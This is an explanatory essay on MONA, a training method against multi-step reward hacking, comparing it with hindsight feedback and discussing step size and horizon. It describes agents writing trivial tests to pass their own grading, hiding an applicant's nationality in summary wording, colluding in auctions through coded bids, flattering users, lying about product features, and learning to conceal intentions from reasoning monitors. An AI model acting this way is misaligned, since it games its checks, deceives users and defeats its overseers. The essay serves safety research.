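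The test also shows that MONA can counteract an existing habit. That requires an overseer who rates the honest step higher than the preparatory one, as the approval in this test was designed to do. Pushing a box in front of the camera gains nothing for a policy that will deliver one box anyway, and it usually takes extra moves. Farquhar and colleagues did not report a similar test with a language model that already wrote trivial tests or slanted its summaries, so the only evidence that incentives matter for language models is that the agents tried the hack without adopting it.

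### An auction without a hack

In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues also describe an environment in which ordinary RL failed to learn the hack they expected. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. In each auction, each agent has a limit, the most it should be willing to pay, and the winner's reward is its limit minus the price. Each agent has the higher limit in half of the auctions, and in some versions the agents can send each other messages.

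Suppose the two agents' limits in one auction are 10 and 8. If both bid up to their limits, the one with the higher limit wins at about 8 and earns about 2. If the other agent doesn't compete, the winner can pay a penny and earn 9.99. The agent that doesn't compete earns nothing in that auction but can expect the other to do the same for it when its own limit is higher, so both earn more over the series.

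MONA trained each agent on one auction at a time, which led to competitive bidding, as the researchers expected. They expected ordinary RL, which counts rewards across all the auctions, to teach the agents to collude. These agents did explore collusion and briefly earned more from it. Some told each other their limits, while others hinted that they would not push hard in the current round. Some opened with a fixed fraction of their limit, such as a half or a quarter. One scheme hid the information in the opening bid, where 0.0001 signalled an unusually high limit and 0.01 a low one.

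None of these arrangements lasted, and the ordinary RL agents went back to competing just like the MONA agents. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training several agents at once over much longer episodes. Because no stable collusion emerged, the experiment cannot show whether MONA prevents it. It does show that ordinary RL does not always learn to cooperate across steps, even when doing so is rewarded. The expected hack did appear in all three environments in the main results, so those results don't indicate how often ordinary RL would learn a hack that its rewards allow.

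### What tasks built for hacking can show

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues write that they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make hacking appear under simple training and be easy to see. This is reasonable in a test of prevention, just as a vaccine trial needs some people in the control group to fall ill. In the two language tasks, MONA and ordinary RL used the same rewards, the hack appeared under ordinary RL, and the designers could measure what they wanted. The results are good evidence that removing credit for later rewards can prevent a multi-step hack in a language model.

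The experiments provide little evidence about how much performance is lost by using MONA. Both language tasks have a faulty outcome reward, so an agent that optimises it less can easily get a higher ground-truth score. To measure the loss, researchers would also need tasks with a correct outcome reward. In the coding task, for example, they could grade the programs on the reliable tests. An agent trained with ordinary RL would then gain nothing from writing trivial tests, and any remaining advantage it had over a MONA agent would show how much performance MONA gives up for safety.

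A two-step task is also easy for the overseer, who has to look only one step ahead. Over a hundred steps, an overseer would have to recognise useful actions whose benefits were still far off, and the agent would have many more opportunities to prepare a hack. Only Camera Dropbox has long episodes, and its approval was calculated from the intended behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaces this calculation with learned approval, in training runs much shorter than the original ones. These runs also use the grid world, so they do not test the method on language models.

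Lindner accepted that nobody trying to improve a coding agent would train it the way the experiment did. He told Filan that the team had wanted realistic demonstrations and started with far more complex coding and multi-agent tasks, but the agents available at the time did not try strategies sensible enough for reinforcement learning to build on. He expected this problem to be much smaller by 2025. He most wanted to see follow-up work on realistic tasks, and was also interested in models that reason at length before answering. Developers often reward only the final answer, which could teach a model to write strange reasoning that happens to help. If they also rewarded reasoning that looks good, the model might continue the same behaviour but hide it, much as the agents did in the loan task.

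Filan proposed an experiment with Go, where the outcome reward is correct. A researcher would train a program like AlphaGo with MONA, using approval from the value function of a strong amateur player or of a Go program at that level. The trained program's strength would show how far MONA can take an agent beyond its overseer, and comparing it with a program trained on wins would show how much ability the method gives up. Lindner liked the proposal and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist.

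## What the approval may and may not depend on

The argument about incentives assumes that the overseer gives each approval without observing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues make this a rule for designers. Approval may use any forecast of how useful an action will be, but no observation of what followed it. The forecast can be a person's score, a handwritten formula or a language model's opinion. Producing the forecast can take much longer than the action did, because training can be paused until it is ready. In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues allow for thousands of hours of research into the possible consequences of one action.

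Suppose the designer of the invented coding task breaks the rule. The overseer waits for the agent to write the program, scores it by how many tests it passes, and uses that score as the approval for the tests, without judging the tests themselves. Trivial tests then get 1.0 and broad tests get 0.6. Training still cuts the episode into single steps and never adds up rewards from different steps, but it favours trivial tests by the same margin as outcome RL.

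Approval of this kind includes the rest of the episode in the reward for one step. Writing trivial tests, previously the first half of a two-step hack, now earns the high reward by itself. This makes it a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. A designer therefore has to check where the approval comes from as well as how the training program splits the episodes.

### Six ways to construct approval

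Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They expect that, if training optimises perfectly, approval that depends more on outcomes will produce higher observed reward and less safety. The table applies their list to the coding task. It assumes that the overseer forecasts how much the tests will help to produce a working program, and that the other approvals are based on the predicted or measured share of the tests that the program passes. An honest but fallible overseer writes programs that pass half of the broad tests and all of the trivial ones.

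| Source of the approval | Who finishes the task | Broad tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's forecast | Overseer | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Overseer's forecast | Agent | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Stronger predictor's forecast | Agent | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Simulation | Overseer | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Simulation | Agent | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Real outcome | Agent | 0.6 | 1.0 |

**The overseer forecasts how they would finish the task themselves.** They base approval only on the current state, the proposed action and their knowledge of their own abilities. They approve an action if it would help them reach the goal. They may still approve a hack if the agent makes a useless action look helpful, or if they would have planned the same hack. This method is very restrictive, because an overseer who couldn't open a chest would give no credit for fetching its key, even if the agent could easily open the chest.

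**The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.** Approval then also depends on the overseer's beliefs about what the agent can do, so the agent can earn approval for starting a plan that the overseer understands but could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they classify the approval in their main experiments this way. These beliefs also create a risk that the overseer will predict a high score without asking how the agent will achieve it.

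The overseer could have a stronger predictor forecast how the action will turn out, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome and the price serves as the forecast. The approval can then depend on facts that the overseer would never have noticed. In the loan task, traders might spot that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality, conclude that the decision will be correct and bid up the price. They have no reason to tell the overseer that the agent is cheating. The overseer would then reward the hack without observing any outcome, so following the rule is not enough to prevent reward hacking.

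**The overseer finishes the task** in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the reward they get. The approval then depends on an actual result, although the agent did not produce the later steps. This prevents hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but not hacks that they might complete without realising it. An agent that can nudge the overseer towards such a hack has an incentive to do so.

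**The agent finishes the task in a simulator.** The approval then depends on the simulated consequences of the agent's own plan. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary RL. An imperfect simulator at least gives no reward for exploiting features it lacks. For example, a simulator with no victims to pay a ransom would not teach an agent to send ransomware. Farquhar and colleagues think this construction loses most of MONA's benefits, and that a designer could just as well use ordinary RL inside the simulator.

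If the agent finishes the task in the real environment and the overseer calculates approval from the final reward as ordinary RL would, the agent can learn every hack that ordinary RL could, and MONA has no benefit.

In the table, the preference switches to trivial tests at the stronger predictor, before anyone observes a continuation. The switch happens because of the question the predictor answers. If the overseer asked a market how well the finished program would do on reliable tests that the agent never sees, the forecasts might favour broad tests. An overseer who personally forecast the share of the agent's own tests that the program would pass would favour trivial ones. The rule restricts where the information comes from, but the designer also has to choose the right thing to forecast.

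The order of the six constructions is an expectation based on reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues leave measurements of how safety and performance change along the list in a realistic task for later research.

### A frozen model finishes the loan task

The MONA paper includes one experiment in which approval came from a simulated continuation. In the loan task, after the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model read it and accepted or rejected the application. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Because the model never changed during training, it and the agent could not develop a code together.

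The agent quickly learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. The frozen model was more likely to accept after an encouraging summary and to reject after a doubtful one, even though nobody had trained it to read tone as a signal. The loan decisions therefore depended on the stated nationality, unlike when the approval came from a language model that only rated the summary.

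The payoffs explain why the agent learned this. If the frozen model decided correctly 60% of the time from neutral summaries, the average approval would be 0.2. A slant that raised its accuracy to 70% would increase the average to 0.4. The agent only has to find wording that the frozen model already responds to, so it doesn't need a partner that is also learning.

Approval that depends on how someone other than the agent would continue can still work. In Camera Dropbox, the approval is the value function of a well-behaved policy, which is in effect the average result of letting that policy finish. This worked because the policy would not push a second box into the hole, no matter where the agent left the boxes. But the frozen model in the loan task could be swayed by what it read, as a human overseer could.

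Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. The main argument against this starts from the fact that a plan can seem good when it isn't.

### The case for hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that overseers should see an action's outcome before they rate it. They criticize ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people usually rate a chatbot's answer as soon as they have read it. Whether the answer was helpful often depends on what people do next, so their ratings include a prediction that the chatbot can influence. Training then rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic.

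They express the difference as two averages. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the state of the world, and let $U(s, z)$ be the benefit the user can expect if they act on $z$ in that world. Feedback given immediately tracks the *foresight value*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s, z)\big]$$

The average runs over $b$, the user's beliefs about the world, which the chatbot has just shaped. The *hindsight value* replaces those beliefs with $P$, the predictions of a separate model of the world:

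$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s, z)\big]$$

The designers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that the chatbot's claims don't affect $P$. The conversation still affects what the user decides to do, but not whether the decision turns out well.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the available models has it. Buying a television with 8K is worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot claims that one model has 8K, and the customer believes this with probability 0.9. The foresight value of the lie is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, while the honest answer is worth 0 because the customer buys nothing. Immediate feedback therefore favours the lie. In hindsight, the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0, so feedback given then favours honesty.

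The main experiment uses a similar task, in which a chatbot sees the prices and features of three products and advises a simulated customer who can't see all of that information. The customer chooses a product or none, and a language model simulates what the customer then finds out. One version of the training collects ratings after this simulation, and another collects them before it. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their choices fell below zero. With simulated hindsight, both rose. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none of the products had it. Liang and colleagues also found in an online study with real participants that hindsight improved both the participants' choices and their satisfaction.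 They published the work in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues understand showing overseers the outcome as a way to address sycophancy, which they classify as a single-step hack. They argue that it can also bring back multi-step hacks, and cite the loan experiment with the frozen model as an example. For future superhuman systems, they think it will be safer to keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as better tools for overseers.

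The two experiments are compatible. In both, an independent model responds to the agent's text, and the agent's reward depends on that response. The main difference is how good the outcome measure is. The chatbot can't change whether a television has the required resolution. In the loan task, the outcome reward encourages the agent to use nationality, which the designers did not want. Hindsight corrects a misleading forecast if the outcome measure is sound, but it carries over the flaws of a bad one. MONA is meant for cases where designers don't trust the measure, so there is good reason to exclude hindsight from the approval.

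Even with their reply, if people are easy to mislead about the future, an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to mislead them within each step, and the rule prevents the overseer from using the most obvious check. The MONA paper's coding task allows both multi-step and single-step hacks. The agent can write trivial tests, which is a multi-step hack, or write a program that just looks up each test's expected output, a single-step hack that Farquhar and colleagues sometimes observed. Neither paper compares foresight with hindsight feedback on this task, so their results don't show which would do less harm when both kinds of hack are possible.

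### Step rewards estimated from outcomes

Some methods produce feedback on each step without anyone judging it. Farquhar and colleagues say their rule excludes several of these, including Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2024). Math-Shepherd scores a step in a maths solution by how often a language model's completions from that point reach the correct answer. It then uses these scores to train a reward model.

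In the coding task, a designer could have the agent write ten programs after each set of tests and average their scores. Trivial tests would average 1.0 and broad tests about 0.6. Averaging over more programs would make the estimate more accurate, but it would still be the wrong basis for approval because it favors trivial tests.

Using a reward model makes the problem harder to see. During the agent's training, the reward model scores the tests without observing what follows, just as an overseer would. But if it was trained on the results of many completions, it will have learned that trivial tests lead to high scores, and it will give them high approval. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule this out in their blog post, saying that approval must not include synthetic process rewards reverse-engineered from outcomes.

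Whether this exclusion matters depends on the task. In a maths problem with a correct answer key, step rewards estimated from final answers give the agent no way to tamper with its grading, though they can still reward a faulty step that happens to lead to the right answer. Using these rewards there has little downside for a designer who is happy to train on outcomes, but they cannot be expected to work as MONA's approval in a task where the agent helps to grade itself.

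### What the overseer may look at

The rule is less clear about information that becomes available around the time of the action.

**The next state.** A reader of the blog post asked how MONA would train an agent that uses a computer. Rohin Shah, the MONA paper's senior author, recommended letting the overseer see the immediate consequence of each action, such as the page that opens when the agent clicks on a link. He thought this was safe and would help avoid silly mistakes.

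Read literally, this conflicts with the MONA paper, which says that approval should not depend on direct observations of an action's consequences. But Shah is right, because in the diagram behind Theorem 3.1 the approval depends on the state that immediately follows the action, though the overseer must not see anything later.

The safety of this exception depends on how much the next state contains. After a click, the next state may be only a new page, but after an email it may include the recipient's reply. If the agent acts for a whole day before the overseer looks, it includes everything the agent achieved that day. An agent that can falsify the next state in one action can also gain approval by doing so, for instance by hiding an error message without fixing the error.

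The overseer may also look at everything that happened before the action, including the results of earlier actions. In Shah's example, an agent should book a table at a restaurant, and an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu". The agent should then go back, and the overseer shouldn't immediately make the same mistake again, because they can see the history. Seeing the result of the first click can improve the overseer's approval for the second, as long as nobody changes the approval for the first afterwards.

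Farquhar and colleagues explicitly allow the agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it. The explanation doesn't include the action's outcome, and it can help the overseer recognise a good plan that they wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that allowing explanations also makes single-step hacks more likely. Training rewards explanations that convince the overseer, whether or not they are true, and an agent that makes a false promise in one step is not penalised for that step when the promise later fails.

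A commenter on the blog post proposed making such persuasion harder by having two AI systems debate which of two steps is better. A human listens until one side convinces them, a judge model learns to imitate the human's choices, and another model learns to give approval from the judge's scores. The commenter would tell the human to prefer several steps they can follow to one larger step they can't, even if the larger step is correct. This proposal satisfies the rule because the debaters argue about each step without seeing where it led. The quality of the approval depends on whether the debate exposes bad steps or just makes them sound better.

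The overseer may also read the reasoning that many language models write out before they act, because this text isn't an outcome of the action. The commenter's proposal treats parts of this reasoning as steps for the overseer to rate.

Letting the grader read a model's reasoning can also make cheating harder to detect. Developers read that reasoning to find out whether the model intends to cheat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model that states such an intention in its reasoning as easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If the grader reads the same text, training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, and a model may learn to leave out its intention to cheat. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 recommending that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step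 reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

Following this recommendation takes care. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a report in which OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and assesses the evidence that the incident did not make the models harder to monitor.

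The MONA paper doesn't settle whether the overseer should read the agent's reasoning. When the agent reasons and acts in the same step, approval trains both, so the agent could learn to write reasoning that looks good to the overseer, and myopic optimization can't prevent this. A designer could ask the agent for a separate explanation and show the overseer that instead of the reasoning. The appearance of the reasoning would then no longer affect approval, though the agent would still have an incentive to make the explanation persuasive. But the overseer would have less information, and could miss a plan that the reasoning would have revealed.

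### What the overseer may have learned before

Any useful forecast relies on experience. A manager who has seen many projects fail judges a new proposal partly by what happened to the old ones. If the rule excluded everything learned from outcomes, nobody could give approval, so it has to allow some learning from earlier episodes. The MONA paper doesn't specify how much.

The incentive theorem doesn't help decide what the approval may depend on. Suppose a designer retrains the overseer after every thousand episodes on how those episodes ended. An action can then influence approvals in later rounds, but those approvals count only towards later actions. The action can't raise its own score this way, so the agent still has no incentive to set up a later reward.

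The hack can still return if the overseer learns from the agent's results. In the coding task, the overseer might start by giving broad tests 0.8 and trivial tests 0.6. If the designer then retrains the overseer to predict the program's score on the agent's own tests, approval falls to 0.6 for broad tests and rises to 1.0 for trivial ones, and the next round of training teaches the agent to write trivial tests. In longer tasks, repeated rounds amount to policy iteration, so the agent can end up behaving much as it would under ordinary RL.

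The overseer could learn from a better measure instead. If people checked the finished programs against reliable tests, and programs written after broad tests passed 70% of these checks while those written after trivial tests passed 30%, retraining would strengthen the overseer's preference for broad tests. The effect of retraining therefore depends on whether earlier episodes taught the overseer what worked or only what scored well. Designers can't always tell these apart, and MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has detected, so even careful verdicts may include some hacks labelled as successes.

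A similar exchange took place under the blog post. A reader suggested letting a weaker, trusted model make the decisions while a stronger model is trained to give advice that the weaker one approves. Someone warned in reply that if the weaker model were also trained to succeed at the task, it would learn to accept whatever the stronger model advised and stop constraining it. In a later reply, someone wrote that training the evaluator only a little on rewards was not a very reassuring way to keep it safe. The writer hoped MONA would work without training the evaluator this way but was willing to try a small amount if it didn't.

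A prediction market raises the same issue, because traders learn from the bets they win and lose. The price at the time of the action is a forecast and complies with the rule, and the blog post lists markets among the permitted sources. But if the bets are eventually settled according to the agent's measured reward, traders earn money by predicting successful hacks. Settling them by a later investigation instead is better, because traders then earn money by predicting what investigators will find, but it protects only against faults that investigators can discover. When a commenter objected that markets are often impossible to interpret, someone replied by pointing to the paper's warning and agreed that with a market, one could no longer claim that individual people understand the agent's strategy.

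### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

So far there is very little evidence on how approval from a trained model affects MONA. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath replaced the exact approval in the grid world with approval that a program had learned from examples. He trained two simple classifiers on moves from recorded episodes. One predicts the probability that the agent will behave as intended, and the other the probability that it will hack. If these are $p_{\text{intended}}$ and $p_{\text{hack}}$, the approval for a move is

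$$r^A = p_{\text{intended}} - p_{\text{hack}}$$

A move that the classifiers associate with a 60% chance of intended behaviour and a 10% chance of hacking would therefore get 0.5. In some runs, Heath also calibrated the classifiers, adjusting their predictions so that events they rate as 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. He varied the number of examples, the calibration method and the optimization horizon, and trained the agents for 768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps.

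He found no strong return to hacking with any of the learned approvals. The best of these runs used a horizon of one step, 512 examples and 1,536 training steps. Its agent never hacked in the evaluation but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, the agent trained with exact approval behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

These two percentages come from very different amounts of training. Farquhar and colleagues trained for about a million steps, roughly 650 times the 1,536 steps in Heath's best run. At 50 moves per full-length episode, 1,536 steps cover only about 31 episodes, and even 3,072 cover only about 61. The agent's average ground-truth score in the best run was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 it would get by wandering for all 50 moves without delivering a box.

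An agent this weak can avoid hacking simply because it lacks the skill. An agent that seldom delivers even one box will seldom block the camera and deliver two, however the approval rates doing so. The published comparison also takes its 91.5% hacking rate for ordinary RL from the long runs. If ordinary RL rarely hacked after 1,536 steps either, the zero rate for learned approval would not be evidence of the approval's effect. Most of the results come from one run per setting, so chance could also have affected them.

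With longer training, the agent might learn the task, or it might discover moves that the classifiers rate too highly. On the second possibility, Heath cites research by Gao and others, who found that a policy optimised against a learned reward model first improves by a more reliable standard and then gets worse because it exploits the model's errors. A short run may stop before this begins. In tabular experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found that agents with very noisy approval were worse at avoiding the hack than agents with no approval, so errors in the approval can do more than slow down learning.

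Heath acknowledges these limits and asks whether the learned approval restrained the agent or was just too weak to teach it anything. Longer runs with several seeds would help answer this, particularly if ordinary RL had the same training budget. They would still not address the problem MONA is mainly meant to solve, because one of his classifiers learned from examples already labelled as hacks. A harder test would train the approval without those labels, so that it had to steer the agent away from a hack its designers had never identified.

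## Choosing the step size and the horizon, and deciding when to use the method

MONA removes the gain from preparing for later steps, but an agent can still earn its reward by any means available within a single step. A designer therefore has to decide how much the agent may do before the overseer judges it, and also whether the protection is worth the loss of performance.

### Hacks that fit into one step

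Sycophancy is the standard example of a hack that needs only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues leave it to other methods, such as scalable oversight.

In another example, from step 2 of the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a long chain of conditions that compared the input with each test in turn and returned the expected output. Such a program passes every test, even well-written ones, without solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that for some reason this happened more under ordinary RL than under MONA.

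The penalty on long programs discouraged looking up the test answers by subtracting 0.002 from the reward for each character. For example, if a program that looks up ten answers needs 400 characters and a real solution needs 150, both earn 1 for passing all the tests, but the penalty leaves the lookup program with 0.2 and the real solution with 0.7. Under ordinary RL, however, the penalty that discouraged this hack also strengthened the incentive to write trivial tests.

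Farquhar and colleagues make what they call a pragmatic argument, claiming that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent because an agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer in one step. The coding task only partly illustrates this. Anyone who read the finished program would see that it looked up its answers, but they would also see that a program that always returns zero doesn't count anything. Sycophancy is harder to detect, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will approve of the flattering answer however carefully they read it.

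A reader of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues thought this weakness might ruin the method. The reader imagined training a computer-using agent on a trillion basic actions, with three language models spending 10,000 tokens debating whether each action was good. One model would argue for the action, one would argue against it, and one would judge. The agent might then learn to "hack the judges" by choosing actions that looked good to them but accomplished nothing.

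Rohin Shah replied that his answer would depend on what kind of failure the reader had in mind. The agent in the example sounded weaker than a human to him, and he wasn't sure why anyone would expect it to hack its judge. He expected ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong click in his restaurant example, which would make the agent somewhat inefficient but not useless. He thought a regular human overseer, or perhaps even a language model, could judge it without any debate. He took no position on how well it would do compared with an agent trained by outcome RL.

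This answers the objection for weak agents, but MONA is meant for strong ones. Another commenter granted that a sufficiently capable agent might confuse its human raters so thoroughly that their ratings became unrelated to real success, but thought it clearly easier to win undeserved approval for the end result of a task that takes weeks than for a single step of it. If that is right, MONA is safer than judging final results, though an agent may still be able to fool the overseer in one step.

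### How large a step should be

The overseer has to catch whatever happens within a step, so Farquhar and colleagues say designers must shrink the step to "the largest unit that they can evaluate accurately". The environment's natural unit, such as one turn of dialogue, may be too large.

Under the rule, each step should be the largest such unit because small steps reduce performance. Within a step, training can discover any strategy that earns a high score, including one the overseer would never have predicted, as long as the overseer can judge the result. An agent that needs approval for every keystroke can use only strategies in which each keystroke looks useful in advance.

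The harm an agent could do in one step also limits the step size. Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be safely smaller than the agent would need to have an unacceptably dangerous effect. Lindner told Filan that a designer should choose the largest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't recover from. This limit can differ from the one set by evaluation, and the designer has to respect whichever is tighter. For example, an overseer may easily see that a large bank transfer was a mistake but be unable to reverse it, while a long mathematical proof may be harmless but very hard to check.

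Lindner suggested finding that limit by combining threat modelling (working out in advance how a model could cause harm in a given time) with tests of how well the overseer judges work of different lengths. He expected to find one range of step sizes that could be argued to be safe and a further range supported only by tests. Better oversight would allow longer steps, so he often imagined using MONA with tools that help overseers evaluate.

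The right step size also depends on how capable the agent is. Farquhar and colleagues think a weak agent might safely take long steps, but they warn that a strongly superhuman one may need very short steps, and that nobody knows how short. A designer who keeps the same step size while the model improves could therefore lose MONA's protection.

#### One click or a hundred

Shah applied this reasoning to the computer-using agent. A basic action might be about ten tokens long, enough to click a button, and he recommended much larger steps of perhaps 100 such actions. In the reader's example, the judges spend 10,000 tokens on every ten tokens of action. With 100 actions to a step, the same debate would cover about 1,000 tokens of action, so the judges would use a hundredth as many tokens per action.

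Larger steps also change what the overseer judges. A person can easily tell whether 100 clicks on a restaurant's website have produced a booking for the right evening, but would find it hard to say whether a single click is useful. Within a step, the agent can click on the wrong link and correct itself without the overseer having to approve the wrong click.

But the website responds after every click, and the agent can use those responses to choose its next action. If training scores the 100 clicks as a unit, it credits the early clicks with what the later ones achieve, which is ordinary RL within the unit. The agent could then learn a hack that takes 60 clicks to prepare and complete. The overseer has to be able to detect any such hack from what they see of the 100 clicks. That may be realistic for a restaurant booking, but not if the agent can also send emails, change security settings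 or write programs that keep running after the step ends.

#### Long reasoning

A model that reasons at length before answering has the opposite problem. If it receives no outside input while writing and is rewarded only at the end, the reasoning and the answer form one step. Training then favours any reasoning that leads to a high score, whether or not anyone can follow it, and MONA does nothing to discourage this.

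A designer can make the steps smaller by stopping the model at intervals and rating each new piece of reasoning. The rater has to understand the earlier reasoning to judge the next piece, so rating gets harder as the reasoning grows. The commenter who proposed that AI systems debate the steps was thinking of this kind of rating, and assumed that people with AI debaters could probably rate agents below superhuman level reliably for up to about a million tokens of reasoning.

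Dividing the reasoning into steps also means grading it, which could teach the model to hide its intentions. A designer would have to weigh that danger against the risk of leaving the reasoning as one long step.

### Counting several steps of reward

Instead of making the steps larger, a designer can keep them small and let each action receive credit for a few steps of later reward. Farquhar and colleagues number this optimization horizon differently in their main formula and their appendix. In the appendix, a horizon of 1 is MONA and a horizon as long as the episode is ordinary RL. With that numbering and no discounting, the objective for a horizon of $h$ steps is

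$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^I(s_{i+1},a_{i+1}) + \dots + r^I(s_{i+h-1},a_{i+h-1}) + r^A(s_{i+h-1},a_{i+h-1})\Big]$$

The agent gets credit for the measured rewards of $h$ steps, starting with the current one. The overseer's approval takes the place of all later rewards. It is added only at the last of the $h$ steps, because adding it at every step would count the same expected reward several times. For $h = 1$, the expression reduces to $r^I + r^A$ for the current step.

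In the task with the coin, the key and the chest, suppose the overseer doesn't know what the key is for and gives it no approval. With a horizon of 1, the agent takes the coin. With a horizon of 2 and no discounting, fetching the key scores $0 + 10 = 10$ against 1 for the coin, so the agent learns to open the chest without the overseer's help, and it would learn this equally well if opening the chest were a reward hack.

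A discount also reduces the influence of later rewards but never removes it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 that arrives 20 steps later still adds about 12 to the score of the current action, so a hack with a large enough reward can outweigh the discount. With a horizon of 10 steps, that later reward adds nothing directly, however large it is, while rewards within the horizon can keep their full weight.

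With a horizon longer than 1, a reward beyond the horizon can still affect training indirectly, because the steps depend on one another. If the horizon is 2, the score for step 1 includes the reward at step 2, which depends on what the agent does there. Training has shaped that behaviour partly through the reward at step 3. The reward at step 3 can therefore affect the score for step 1, even though the objective for step 1 doesn't include it. This doesn't happen with a horizon of 1. Farquhar and colleagues call the dynamics at longer horizons hard to predict, but expect them to be more benign than optimizing for the distant reward itself.

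Lengthening the horizon and lengthening the step have similar but not identical effects. If the designer groups ten actions into a step with one score at the end, the first action gets credit for something that happens nine actions later, while the tenth gets credit only for itself. With a horizon of 10, every action gets credit for results equally far ahead. A longer horizon also lets the designer keep separate rewards for individual actions, which may be useful if the overseer can judge each action.

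### How far an agent can look ahead in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues tested horizons from 1 up to the full 50 moves in the grid world where an agent can block a camera and push a second box into a hole. They used the tabular algorithm and recorded whether the agent failed at the task, did it as intended or hacked the reward. According to their description, the program adds the approval to every reward, not only to the last one within the horizon, so the exact sums behind these results are uncertain.

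When approval was calculated from a well-behaved policy, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of 1. As the horizon grew, it began to hack, first from the starting positions where the hack takes few moves and eventually from nearly all of them. Lindner told Filan that the agent starts hacking when the horizon is long enough to cover both the preparation for the hack and the reward from it.

#### Errors in the approval

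Exact approval is unrealistic, so the researchers also used the policy's values with random noise added as approval. One noise level they plotted had a standard deviation of 0.9. A single useful move raises the exact approval by only 0.01, so noise of that size almost completely hides which moves make progress.

With noisy approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed at the task. A longer horizon helped because the agent could see the real reward for pushing a box into the hole and needed less guidance from the overseer. If the horizon was too long, the agent hacked. The agent did the task as intended over a range of horizons between these extremes. In the interview, Lindner gave 5 to 15 steps as a rough example of this range.

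Noise raises the lower limit of this range because the agent has to look further ahead to make up for bad advice. The upper limit hardly changes, since the hack still requires the same number of moves. Lindner said he had expected the noise to do much more damage. Still, the designer of a real system couldn't plot the range without knowing the hack in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues also set the approval to zero everywhere. The agent then needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, because every move carries a penalty of 0.01 and only the push that puts a box into the hole gives a positive reward. With a horizon of 1, an agent several moves away from that push has no reason to prefer one move to another.

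The agent without approval still avoided the hack better than the one with very noisy approval, presumably because noise can make a move in front of the camera look valuable. Farquhar and colleagues see this as consistent with the short horizon making the agent safe and the approval making it competent. The result also shows that bad approval can make the agent less safe. If an overseer has very little idea which steps are useful, training without their forecasts may be better, provided the task is short enough for the agent to learn from measured rewards.

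Lindner considered random noise a fairly benign error. He expected dangerous hacks to be subtle and hard to find by chance, so he thought even approval based on a random policy would probably not lead an agent to them. A systematic error is more worrying because it could favour the preparation for a hack every time. He expected people would usually correct a bias once someone pointed it out, and said this might be a crux. If an agent showed the overseers that another choice would have been better and they did not change their ratings, the bias would persist. He hoped research on biases in human ratings of chatbots would help settle the question.

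#### Harder hacks

In another set of tests, the grid contained four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned to hack. Larger grids gave similar results to the original grid, except that both the intended behaviour and the hack required a longer horizon.

The same reasoning applies to step size. If the easiest hack takes 30 actions, a ten-action step is short enough to break it up, but a 50-action step lets the agent complete it before the overseer looks. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers won't know how complex the hack is and will have to estimate conservatively.

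A longer horizon usually produces a more powerful agent with more potential for multi-step hacks, but not always. In the small decision problem with the upper and lower paths, looking two steps ahead instead of one lowers the return from 91 to −91. This complicates the strategy of starting at a horizon of 1 and lengthening it gradually for as long as the agent improves, because a drop in performance doesn't prove that the horizon is already too long. Good behaviour at one horizon also doesn't prove that every shorter one is safe.

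Lindner told Filan that this counterexample had stopped the team from proving general results about the horizon. They would have needed to assume that plans which end very badly seldom look good at the start, and they found no version of this assumption that satisfied them. Filan suggested treating each reward as a random change from the one before, so that the reward in two steps would usually be a better predictor of the distant future than the reward in one. Lindner liked the idea, but they did not develop it.

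### What the method costs

MONA's main drawback is that it loses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, probably including AlphaGo's Move 37. The performance theorems don't quantify this loss for a real overseer.

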